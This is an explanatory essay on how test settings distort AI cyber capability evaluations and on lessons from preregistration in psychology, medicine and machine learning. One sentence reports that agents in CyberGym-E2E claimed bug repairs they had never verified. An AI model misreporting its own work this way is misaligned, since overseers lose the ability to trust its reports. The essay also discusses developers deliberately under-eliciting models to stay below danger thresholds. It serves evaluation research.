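# Preregistration and full disclosure of test settings in AI cyber capability evaluations

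## How choices in an AI bug-finding test can distort its result

An AI cyber capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can find or exploit vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, government institutes run them to judge how dangerous a model is, and university groups run them to compare models. Shared rules for this work are still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards institute NIST asked for comments on a draft guide by the end of March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

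Each evaluator decides how many tries and what tools the model gets, when to stop and which results to publish. Most of these decisions look reasonable individually, but together they can change a score substantially. Psychologists coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for defensible choices in running, analysing and reporting a study that a researcher can bend, knowingly or not, towards a wanted result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists such choices in tests of AI systems, including the model version, the wording of the prompt, the number of samples and the criteria for excluding a run.

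### From target to published score

A team testing how well a model finds bugs must choose what code the model will search. The team can use the current version of a program and hope the model finds a zero-day, a vulnerability that the program's maintainers do not yet know about, but then nobody knows how many bugs there are to find. Or it can use an old version with a flaw that the maintainers have since repaired. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, built from old versions. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, collected from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs streams of random input and records what makes them crash.

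The choice of tasks limits what a score can show. CyberGym covers memory errors, mostly in C and C++ code, because an automatic check can recognise them, so a model could do badly on it but well at finding logic flaws in websites. Filtering the tasks narrows the test further. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which the model must also repair the flaws it finds. One filtering step cut its candidate tasks from about 1,200 to about 800, mainly because the AI system preparing them could not compile the project, could not find its tests or changed the build too much. The remaining tasks probably lean towards software that AI systems handle well.

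The information given to the model also affects its score. Wang and colleagues defined four levels of help. At level 0, the model gets only the code. Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, level 2 adds a trace of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the repair. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at level 0 and about 9% at level 1. A press release could describe success at any of the four levels as "finding vulnerabilities", though only level 0 requires the model to search from scratch.

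A model on its own only produces text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus the software that runs it in a loop of reading the current state, choosing an action, carrying it out and observing the result. This software, called the scaffold or, in some sources, the harness, gives the model prompts, tools, memory and a sequence of steps. The choice of scaffold can greatly change a model's score. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets 60 tasks in which an agent must write an input that makes a real program take a chosen branch of its code, which is one part of finding bugs. The model GLM-5.1 solved 23.3% of them in one scaffold and 1.7% in another. Raising the same model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 25.0% to 38.3%, but that is a difference of eight tasks with one try at each, so luck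 could account for a good part of it.

The team then sets its budgets. An attempt is one run of a model on one task, from the first prompt to the final answer or cut-off. The attempt budget is the number of attempts allowed per task. The token budget is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model may read and write in one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers have measured how much the token budget alone affects a score. Evaluators also cap time and money. In CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues allowed 90 minutes and $10 per task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found and repaired a bug in 37.9% of tasks. When the spending cap was lifted, it did so in 62.6%.

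A test's configuration consists of the model version, scaffold, prompts, tools, budgets, sampling settings and scoring rule. Even when all of these are fixed, results vary by chance between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their setups ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks. Scores from identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and they still varied at temperature 0, which should in theory remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Wiedmann and colleagues found that rerunning science tasks changed whether the agent finished in 42% of configurations, and estimated that a reliable comparison needs about five runs. Neither study tested security tasks, but nothing about bug-finding suggests that its results would vary less. The team therefore needs a stopping rule, which sets whether attempts end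 after a fixed number, at the first success, or when the money runs out.

Scoring is difficult because an agent's own report is poor evidence of what it achieved. Anthropic's engineering guidance on agent tests separates the transcript (the full record of a run) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). For example, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Shi and colleagues found that agents in CyberGym-E2E similarly claimed repairs they had never verified. In bug-finding, an unchecked report can be a false positive, meaning that the reported vulnerability is not real.

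CyberGym runs the agent's input on two versions of a program and gives credit only if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. This limits credit to the intended bug, but it also excludes other real bugs the agent finds. Wang and colleagues recorded 759 inputs that earned no credit because they crashed the repaired versions, and on further investigation found nine zero-days among them. CyberGym-E2E uses a looser rule that credits any bug the agent finds and repairs. Under that rule, Shi and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 19.2%, though only 7.6% of its runs fixed the bug the task's designers intended. A report can fairly give either figure if it states which rule it used.

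Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a test machine crashing. In SWE-Test, Shi and colleagues excluded unscored runs from their pass rates and warned that comparisons across different denominators need caution. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in a popular coding benchmark for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 334 of 477 tasks would score 70%, but it would score 67% if the 23 missing tasks counted as failures.

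The last decision is what to publish: every configuration, or the one that came out best.

### What repetition does to a number

Let p be the probability that one attempt finds a given bug, and suppose that attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, which evaluators call pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of finding a bug on each independent attempt, its chance of finding it at least once is 9.6% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. A reader who sees the 63% without the number of attempts will think the model is far more reliable than it is.

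For a benchmark with many tasks, the score is the average of the formula's results for each task, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains. Calculating it requires each task's success rate, not just the average rate. For example, a model might succeed in 10% of single attempts across a benchmark. If it has a 10% chance on every task, ten attempts per task raise its score to 65%. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score stays at 10% after ten attempts.

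Nobody knows p, so evaluators must estimate pass@k from runs. The obvious shortcut is to put the observed success rate into the formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased answer and used another estimator. Make n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

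averaged over tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k attempts, drawn from the n on record, that contain no success. With 20 attempts, 2 successes and k = 10, the estimate is 76%. The shortcut gives 65% on the same data, and on average it comes out too low. It helps to make n a good deal larger than k; if the two are equal, the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 100%. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per task for values of k up to 100.

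In an early example from the same work, a code-writing model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. The best temperature also depended on the number of attempts. For one mid-sized model it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because higher temperatures make attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to work. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for 100 attempts and then reports a single-attempt rate will understate the model's ability.

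Pass@k relies on two assumptions that can fail in bug-finding tests. The first is that attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, and evaluators sometimes break this assumption on purpose. In CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second try at each failed task, along with a summary of the first try and feedback on what went wrong, and its score rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. This procedure is legitimate, but it differs from two fresh attempts. The second assumption is that something can identify the successful attempt. A crash detector does this for memory errors. Where no such detector exists, a person has to read the failures too, and pass@k does not measure how many false positives that person must check.

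The rule for when to stop testing can also distort the result, though less obviously. Suppose a team runs attempts until the first success, on attempt N, and reports a success rate of 1/N. If each attempt has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, N averages 100, but the reported rate averages about 4.7%. Early successes inflate this average because a success on the first attempt gives an estimate of 100%, while a very late one can only lower the estimate from 1% towards zero. The exact expected value is −p ln(p) / (1 − p). Roughly one team in ten would succeed within ten attempts and publish a rate of 10% or more. Fixing the number of attempts beforehand removes the bias. Continuing until the second success and reporting 1/(N − 1), where N is now the attempt on which that success comes, also removes it.

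Choosing the best of several configurations inflates a score even when every run is sound. If ten configurations each truly solve 20% of tasks and the team tries each on 20 tasks, a typical one solves four. Scores vary by chance, though, and the best of the ten solves nearly seven on average, so the published score is about 34%. The effect is smaller with more tasks. On 500 tasks, the best score would average about 23%.

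Selection of this kind has happened at scale on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes developers who privately tested several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chatbots, and published only the top one. In its simulation, testing 20 private variants added about 50 points to a score of 1,200. The ten-configuration sum above overstates the problem by treating the configurations as independent, since variants of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. An outsider who sees only the top variant doesn't know how many were tested or how many independent ones they are equivalent to.

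### Four kinds of claim

How much these choices matter depends on what the evaluator claims. They least affect the claim that a model found a particular bug. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the current versions of 431 projects, got 56 crashes, and confirmed 22 distinct zero-days by hand. Those 22 bugs are real however many attempts they took. The number of attempts affects the cost of finding them, and a reader may still ask whether a human hint helped.

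A success rate holds only for the denominator and test configuration used to measure it. GPT-5's 22 zero-days amount to one for every 20 projects searched, or one for every 79 of the 1,748 programs built from those projects. Neither ratio is the share of the bugs present that GPT-5 found, because nobody knows how many bugs exist.

A claim that one model beats another depends on two success rates, so it is subject to the problems that affect each. In SWE-Test, Shi and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 41.7% to 35.0% under the Claude Code scaffold, but DeepSeek led by 20.7% to 10.0% under a scaffold called Terminus 2. With about 60 tasks and a single try at each, either lead could be partly luck, which is another reason not to rank the models on these results. Budgets can also change the order. In CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 came third under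 a $10 cap, where its high price per token cut short more than half its runs. Without the cap, it scored 34.1% and came first, though the other models were still capped. Capping dollars and capping minutes are both defensible ways to make a comparison fair, but they produce different winners. The problem is worse on general leaderboards, where Yang and Chen audited 394 leads between neighbouring models and found that 391 lacked statistical support, before any allowance for selection.

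Test results give the weakest support to the claim that a model cannot do something. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, there is a 37% chance that a hundred attempts will all fail. Failures are also evidence only about the configuration tested. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a success proves a lower bound on ability, while no number of failures proves an upper bound. They cite the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of memory flaw. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Their conclusion is perhaps too strong for practical purposes, since a large, varied and well-funded effort that finds nothing is some evidence of inability, but the published 5% result understated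 the model's ability by a factor of twenty.

### Errors in both directions

Selective reporting overstates a model's skill, as when evaluators stop testing after a lucky result, report only the best of ten configurations, or leave out failures. Evaluators can also understate skill by doing too little elicitation, which is the work of finding the prompts, tools and budgets that bring out what a model can do. This happens often. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) cites the Naptime result alongside InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles on which reported AI success rose from about 40% to 92% after five weeks of elicitation.

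Which error is more likely depends partly on who is testing and why. A company selling a bug-finding product gains from a high score, while a developer that has promised extra safeguards once a model crosses a danger threshold gains from a low one. The developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by giving the model a poor scaffold and a small budget. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, addresses this risk in its elicitation guidelines. It tells evaluators to fix "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, and to leave "real" ones, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. It also says that evaluators' discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat should not lower the total score.

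The guidelines also recommend using whichever version of the model and scaffold performs best, which seems to risk the inflation shown in the ten-configuration calculation. METR's solution is for evaluators to tune prompts and tools on a development set of tasks, then score on a separate test set. Picking the best of ten configurations on one set and measuring it again on the other gives an unbiased estimate for that configuration, which in the example above is 20% rather than 34%. Evaluators can therefore try as hard as possible to bring out a model's ability without overstating it, provided that readers can tell which tasks were used for tuning.

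Four remedies address these problems. Preregistration means recording a study's questions, methods and analysis, with a date, before anyone knows the results, so that researchers cannot adjust the stopping rule or budgets to get the result they want. Full disclosure means publishing every configuration tried, so that readers can see whether a score is the best of ten. Reporting failures means including attempts that found nothing, false positives and excluded runs along with the successes. Independent repetition means another team either reruns the original materials (reproduction) or tests the same claim with new runs, targets or tools (replication).

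## Psychology and medicine: registering a study before running it

Medical researchers began registering clinical trials in a public database around 2000, and psychologists took up a similar practice about twelve years later. Both groups wanted to stop researchers from making choices after seeing the results and then reporting only the version that worked. Later studies found mixed evidence that this helped. Registration seems to change results most when someone reviews the plan beforehand, and many researchers who register a plan depart from it without telling readers.

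### How ordinary choices produced false results

Most psychology experiments end in a significance test. The researcher calculates a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if there is no real effect, and by convention calls the result significant when p is 0.05 or lower. When there is no real effect, about 5% of tests should still produce a significant result, which is called a false positive.

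*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" and used simulations to calculate how much ordinary flexibility raises the false-positive rate. The simulations covered thousands of experiments with no real effect, each analysed as a flexible researcher might. A researcher who measures two related outcomes, and can report either one or their average, gets a false positive 9.5% of the time. One who tests 20 people per group, then adds ten more per group if the result isn't significant, gets one 7.7% of the time. The rate is 11.7% for a researcher who can choose whether to adjust for gender, and 12.6% for one who can choose whether to drop one of three experimental conditions. A researcher who can do all four gets a false positive 61% of the time.

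Checking results more often makes the stopping problem worse. If a researcher starts with 10 people per group, repeats the test after adding each further person per group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group, the false-positive rate is 22%. This is similar to stopping a bug-finding test at the first success. It was normal practice, and Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop after looking at interim results.

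They also ran a real experiment to support an impossible claim, that a song can change a listener's age. In their first account, 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (20.1 against 21.5 years, p = 0.04).

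Everything in that account was true, but it left out important details. The study had 34 participants, including a third group that listened to a children's song. The team collected a dozen pieces of information from each person, including an estimate of the square root of 100, and chose to adjust only for father's age. They analysed the data after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, p was 0.33.

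Simmons and colleagues proposed a remedy based mostly on disclosure. Authors would set a stopping rule before collecting data and report it, collect at least 20 observations per group, list every variable and condition, and give the results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. An author who wanted to hide a condition would then have to write something false, which is much riskier than leaving it out.

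They did not think publishing the raw data could replace such a list. Readers should not have to analyze a dataset to learn that a finding depends on father's age, and a researcher who can omit a condition from the paper can also omit it from the data. An AI evaluator who released thousands of transcripts but no list of the configurations tried would leave readers with the same problems.

Disclosure also misses cases where a researcher runs only one analysis but the data influenced which one. Gelman and Loken (2013) describe this problem in *The garden of forking paths*. Let y be the data, T the statistical test and φ the set of analysis choices, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. A researcher who preregisters computes T(y; φ), with φ fixed in advance. A researcher who "fishes" computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think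 most researchers do neither and instead compute T(y; φ(y)), where the analysis choices depend on the data.

Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. A researcher who finds the expected pattern only among men can explain that men are more ideological, and one who finds it only among women can explain that women are more sensitive to context. Either analysis would fit the original hypothesis, and the researcher would honestly report having run just one. The p-value would still be wrong, because it is calculated as if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

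Full disclosure can't expose a choice of analysis that was influenced by the data, since there is only one analysis to disclose. Registration's main added benefit is that it prevents this by fixing the choice before anyone sees the data. An AI evaluator can make the same mistake by reading a batch of failed runs, deciding that a faulty test machine spoiled them and repeating them. The decision may be correct, but the evaluator would probably not have looked so hard for faults in a batch of successes. Gelman and Loken add that the problem is small where real differences are large and measurements precise, so it casts far more doubt on a narrow lead between two models than on a leap from 5% to 71%.

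Researchers could only guess how much of the published literature was wrong until large teams began repeating studies. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes how 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. They asked the original researchers for materials and for comments on the plan, then registered each protocol publicly before running it. Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported significant results, but only 35 of those 97 (36%) did so again when repeated. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology held up, compared with a quarter in social psychology.

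The replications had an average power of 92%, meaning a 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported. About 89 of the 97 should therefore have succeeded if the original effect sizes were right. The 36% is not the share of findings that are true, because a replication can miss a real effect, particularly one the original study exaggerated, or differ from the original in some unnoticed way.

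Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) reject the common name for this period in psychology, the "replication crisis". They argue that the crisis was the preceding decades of bad methods, and that this period brought bigger samples, published replications and hundreds of researchers preregistering their work. Medicine had a related problem with unpublished studies. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, against 48% of those with negative results.

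### Three ways to register a study

The trial registry is the oldest of the three in wide use. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database of clinical trials. A research team enters the trial's purpose, design, eligibility rules and locations. It also names the primary outcome, which is the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked, and lists any secondary outcomes. Anyone can later compare the entry with the published paper, or see that no paper appeared. Many major journals made registration a condition of publication shortly after 2001, according to *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015).

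Psychologists usually preregister on a general-purpose site such as the Open Science Framework. The researchers write down their hypotheses, variables, sample size, exclusion rules and statistical analysis, and the site stores a frozen, dated copy. They then run the study, link to the plan in their paper and, in principle, report every departure from it. Generally nobody reviews the plan. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked a paper against its plan only if the plan was permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, held by a third party and easy to identify as the final version. These are basic requirements, but several plans in a leading journal did not meet them.

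A registered report moves peer review to before the study. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a 2025 guide, explains that researchers first submit a Stage 1 manuscript with their question, methods and analysis plan, but no data. Reviewers judge whether the study can answer a question worth asking, and may ask for changes. If they are satisfied, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then collect the data and submit a Stage 2 manuscript with results and discussion. They can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but can add exploratory analyses.

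The promise to publish removes the author's main reason for wanting a positive result and stops the journal from rejecting a negative one. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, though *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces a prototype to a parapsychology journal in the mid-1970s. More than 300 journals now offer the format, and researchers who study automatic bug-finding tools have also tried it.

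### Whether registered studies report different results

If flexible choices inflate the number of positive results, registered studies should report fewer. In heart medicine, Kaplan and Irvin collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements that a US government institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later.

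None of the earlier teams had registered their trials before publication, and all of the later ones had. Selective choice of outcomes could plausibly explain the drop. Seven of the earlier papers never specified a primary outcome. Among the later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which a team that hadn't registered its trial could have presented as the main finding.

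Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design cannot show that registration caused the drop. The registered trials were all published later than the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. They ruled out tougher comparison treatments, among other explanations, because the share of trials using a placebo barely changed. But they could not rule out improvements in routine heart care, which leave a new drug less room to help, or the institute's closer involvement in designing later trials.

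Their list of trials raises another doubt. Twelve of the 25 registered trials first received funding before 1997, when the registry did not yet exist. Those teams must have registered partway through, which may have limited how they reported their results but not how they designed their trials.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports in psychology with the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. This large gap may not be due to registration alone, because the format also changes other things, including who reviews the plan and what the journal will accept. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt.

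Preregistration without review looks much weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same year. In the preregistered studies, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in the others. Effects were a little smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference was not significant.

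The preregistered studies were better in other ways. They included a power analysis to justify the sample size in 55% of cases, compared with 23% of the others, and their median sample was 216 people rather than 116. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a drop in false positives, but Van den Akker and colleagues still found no difference after adjusting for sample size.

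They also summarise two earlier comparisons that mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistrations. Schäfer and Schwarz found that 64% of results were positive in preregistered work, against 79% in unregistered work. Toth and colleagues found 48% against 66%, and also found that 43% of the preregistered studies had set a stopping rule in advance, against 2% of the others. This last difference is encouraging for AI evaluations, where preregistration may likewise discourage evaluators from stopping after a lucky run.

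*The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, May 2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024, of which 10% were preregistered. Among papers with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of preregistered studies and 56% of those that weren't preregistered.

Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, used a registry at Edinburgh University to examine parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers. The registry's administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and ask for revisions to almost all of them. Researchers cannot hide or withdraw an accepted plan after testing begins. Registered studies supported 16% of their hypotheses, while unregistered studies supported 47%.

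| Comparison | Type of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin, heart trials | Trial registry | 8% | 57% |
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology | Registry that reviews plans | 16% | 47% |
| Toth and colleagues, psychology | Mixed | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, psychology | Mixed | 64% | 79% |
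| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | Mostly unreviewed plans | 45% | 56% |
| van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | Unreviewed plans | 69% | 68% |

The gap tends to be wider where someone examines the plan than where researchers simply post it. Wiseman and Watt draw the same conclusion, though Watt helped to found the Edinburgh registry. The rows are not strictly comparable because the teams counted different things. Scheel and colleagues took one hypothesis per paper and counted partial support as positive, while van den Akker and colleagues included many secondary results. That probably explains much of the difference between their figures for ordinary papers, 96% and 68%.

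Parapsychology is a useful test because most scientists believe there is nothing to find. If they are right, sound studies should support about 5% of their hypotheses, so a rate of 16% suggests that review of the plan left some errors in place. Wiseman and Watt mention two possible causes. One is flaws in the experiments that no analysis plan would fix, such as a participant picking up clues by ordinary means. The other is missing results, since only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry had posted theirs, and the rest may have been less favourable.

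None of these teams randomly assigned researchers to register or not. Researchers who volunteer to preregister may already be more careful, or more junior, and matching studies by topic and year does not correct for that. A low rate of positive results is also only an indirect sign of honesty, since small, insensitive studies would produce one too. The evidence shows that studies with reviewed plans report fewer positive results, but it cannot establish how large an effect registration itself has.

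### Whether researchers follow their plans

Preregistration restrains researchers only if they follow their plan or disclose where they departed from it. Claesen and colleagues checked every article that earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans, four because they were too hard to identify or find and seven because they lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis.

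Of the 27 studies that remained, two followed the plan fully and one disclosed all its departures. The other 24 each failed to fully disclose at least one departure. These departures most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12), the choices most useful to someone trying to reach statistical significance.

Some departures were trivial. In one study, the researchers mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80 and reported it. Other departures were sensible responses to events. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* argues that departing from a plan can improve a study, and that the problem is failing to report it. Only four papers in that review, 28% of the sample, were free of undisclosed departures. Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt wherever a vague plan was compatible with the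 paper, so their count of departures is probably low. They also state that they did not preregister their own study.

Larger and newer samples give little sign of improvement. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) covers 300 studies and again reports frequent undisclosed departures from the plan. Bennett and colleagues compared the hypotheses in 134 preregistered sports science papers with the original plans and found that 93 of the plans (69%) contained either no hypothesis or a different one. Medicine has been registering studies for longer, but Wiseman and Watt cite research showing that in about a third of registered trials, the primary outcome in the paper does not match the one in the registry.

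These audits were possible only because the plans were public. Readers can't count how often an unregistered study departed from its plan. But a preregistration badge is of little use unless someone compares the paper with its plan, which is slow. The comparison could be easier for an AI evaluation, because software can check the planned budget or number of attempts against a log.

### Objections to preregistration

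*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) argues that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. If a theory is so loose that it could predict almost anything, registering one prediction doesn't improve the theory, and a successful result tells us little. When a theory is precise enough to determine its predictions, it hardly matters when someone wrote them down. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues, more mildly, that preregistration is necessary but that replicable findings don't necessarily add up to knowledge.

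Defenders of preregistration can accept most of this objection. Preregistration is meant to keep stated error rates accurate, and a good theory does not stop a researcher from dropping inconvenient data. The objection is also weaker when a study measures a rate, such as how often a model finds a bug in 100 attempts, than when it tests an explanation. Evaluators would still need to justify their choice of tasks, since a carefully registered test can measure the wrong thing.

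Vague plans are a more practical worry. A plan to "exclude outliers" still lets the researcher decide later which data to drop. According to a summary published by IOPS, a Dutch graduate school, Olmo van den Akker's 2024 thesis found that preregistrations typically described hypotheses and statistical models poorly, but that longer templates produced plans that another team could more easily carry out. This favours templates that ask about the choices specific to a field, as one now does for AI agents. The Edinburgh registry's many requests for revision suggest that review helps too.

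Researchers can also register after they have seen the data. A time stamp shows only when a plan was posted, so it can't rule this out. Claesen and colleagues tried to record whether authors had registered before, during or after data collection, but found that this was not feasible. Registered reports make this kind of cheating harder, because reviewers often change the method, and data collected earlier would then no longer fit it. The risk is greater in AI testing than in medicine, because an evaluator could run a hundred attempts overnight and register the next morning, while a five-year heart trial would be hard to keep secret until it was finished.

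Some psychologists fear that registration discourages exploration and produces dull papers. Simmons and colleagues said in 2011 that researchers should still explore freely, provided that they label the result as exploratory or confirm it in a fresh study. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity. In the comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, preregistered papers took no longer to get through review and received slightly more citations.

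An embarrassing case for the reformers involved a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In it, Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories using large samples, preregistration and open methods achieved a high replication rate for their new findings. Its authors included Leif Nelson, a co-author of *False-Positive Psychology*, and Brian Nosek, a co-founder of the Center for Open Science, which runs the Open Science Framework. In 2024, two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, compared the paper with its public records and found that the analyses behind its headline claim had not been preregistered, although the paper said they had.

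The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The researchers agreed that their statement about preregistration was wrong, but disputed the editors' other concerns, including that they had chosen outcomes after seeing the data. They had preregistered the individual experiments, but not the overall analysis that combined them. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by registering each benchmark run but deciding how to combine the scores only after the runs.

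## Machine learning: checklists, budget curves and audits of papers

Machine learning researchers had many of the same problems as psychologists, but they mostly ask authors to disclose what they did once the work is finished and seldom ask them to commit to a plan before it starts. A typical paper proposes a method and reports that it beats earlier ones on a benchmark. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to replicate the results of 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% where the original authors helped and 4% where they did not reply. Authors who doubted their results may have been less willing to help, but the gap suggests that many papers leave out details that another team needs.

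### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

In 2019, NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, introduced a checklist for authors, a policy on sharing code, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers.

Authors had to fill in the checklist when they submitted a paper and again when they handed in the final version. They answered each item with yes, no or not applicable, and could add a comment. Several items covered choices that also matter in bug-finding tests. Authors had to say whether they gave the exact number of evaluation runs, explained any excluded data and defined their error bars. They also had to say whether they reported the range of hyperparameters they considered (settings chosen before training, such as how fast the model learns) and how they chose the best ones.

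Pineau and colleagues report that authors claimed a clear description of the model or algorithm for 97% of submissions, and a clear definition of the statistics used for 87%. For 36%, authors said that error bars did not apply to their results. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of that 36% probably contained experiments run without measuring how much the results varied.

Nobody systematically checked the answers, but one item allows a rough test. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. The other 28.5% were not necessarily all false answers, because some reviewers may have missed a link.

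The code policy had a clearer effect. NeurIPS "expected" code for accepted papers with a new algorithm by the final deadline, but did not enforce this, and it accepted code that could not run without private data or special hardware. Even so, 74.4% of accepted papers came with code, up from less than half the year before. Reviewers reported in 5,298 responses that a submission included code, and in 2,255 of those they said they had looked at it.

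In the reproduction challenge, volunteers from 73 institutions, many of them students doing a course project, signed up to reproduce 173 papers. Reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports, equivalent to about 6% of the papers NeurIPS accepted that year. Pineau and colleagues declined to give an overall success rate because most reports found that some results held up and others did not.

They also acknowledge having no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. Every submission used the checklist, so there was no comparison group. Papers whose authors answered "yes" were accepted more often, but that may reflect the papers' topics or what reviewers expected. About a third of reviewers found the answers useful.

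NeurIPS came closest to registered reports with two workshops on preregistration, in 2020 and 2021, but its main conference continued to review finished papers. The workshops probably stayed small because authors had little to gain from them. A workshop paper helps a researcher's career less than a conference paper, and waiting for reviews before running experiments delays researchers who are competing to beat a benchmark. Machine learning researchers also tend to develop methods by running many quick experiments, so they have often seen the results by the time they can write a precise plan.

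### Expected best performance for a given budget

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to report results that addresses the best-of-ten problem. Researchers usually train a model with many hyperparameter configurations, compare them on validation data (examples set aside for tuning), and publish only the best configuration's score on separate test data. Dodge and colleagues suggest that researchers also publish a curve showing the best validation score a team could expect after trying one configuration, two configurations, and so on up to the number actually tried.

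The calculation needs no extra experiments. Let V be the score of one configuration picked at random. The best of n configurations scores v or lower only if all n do, which has probability P(V ≤ v)^n. The probability that the best score is exactly v is therefore P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n, and the expected best score is

E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n],

where the sum runs over every score observed. The team estimates P(V ≤ v) as the share of all its trials that scored v or lower.

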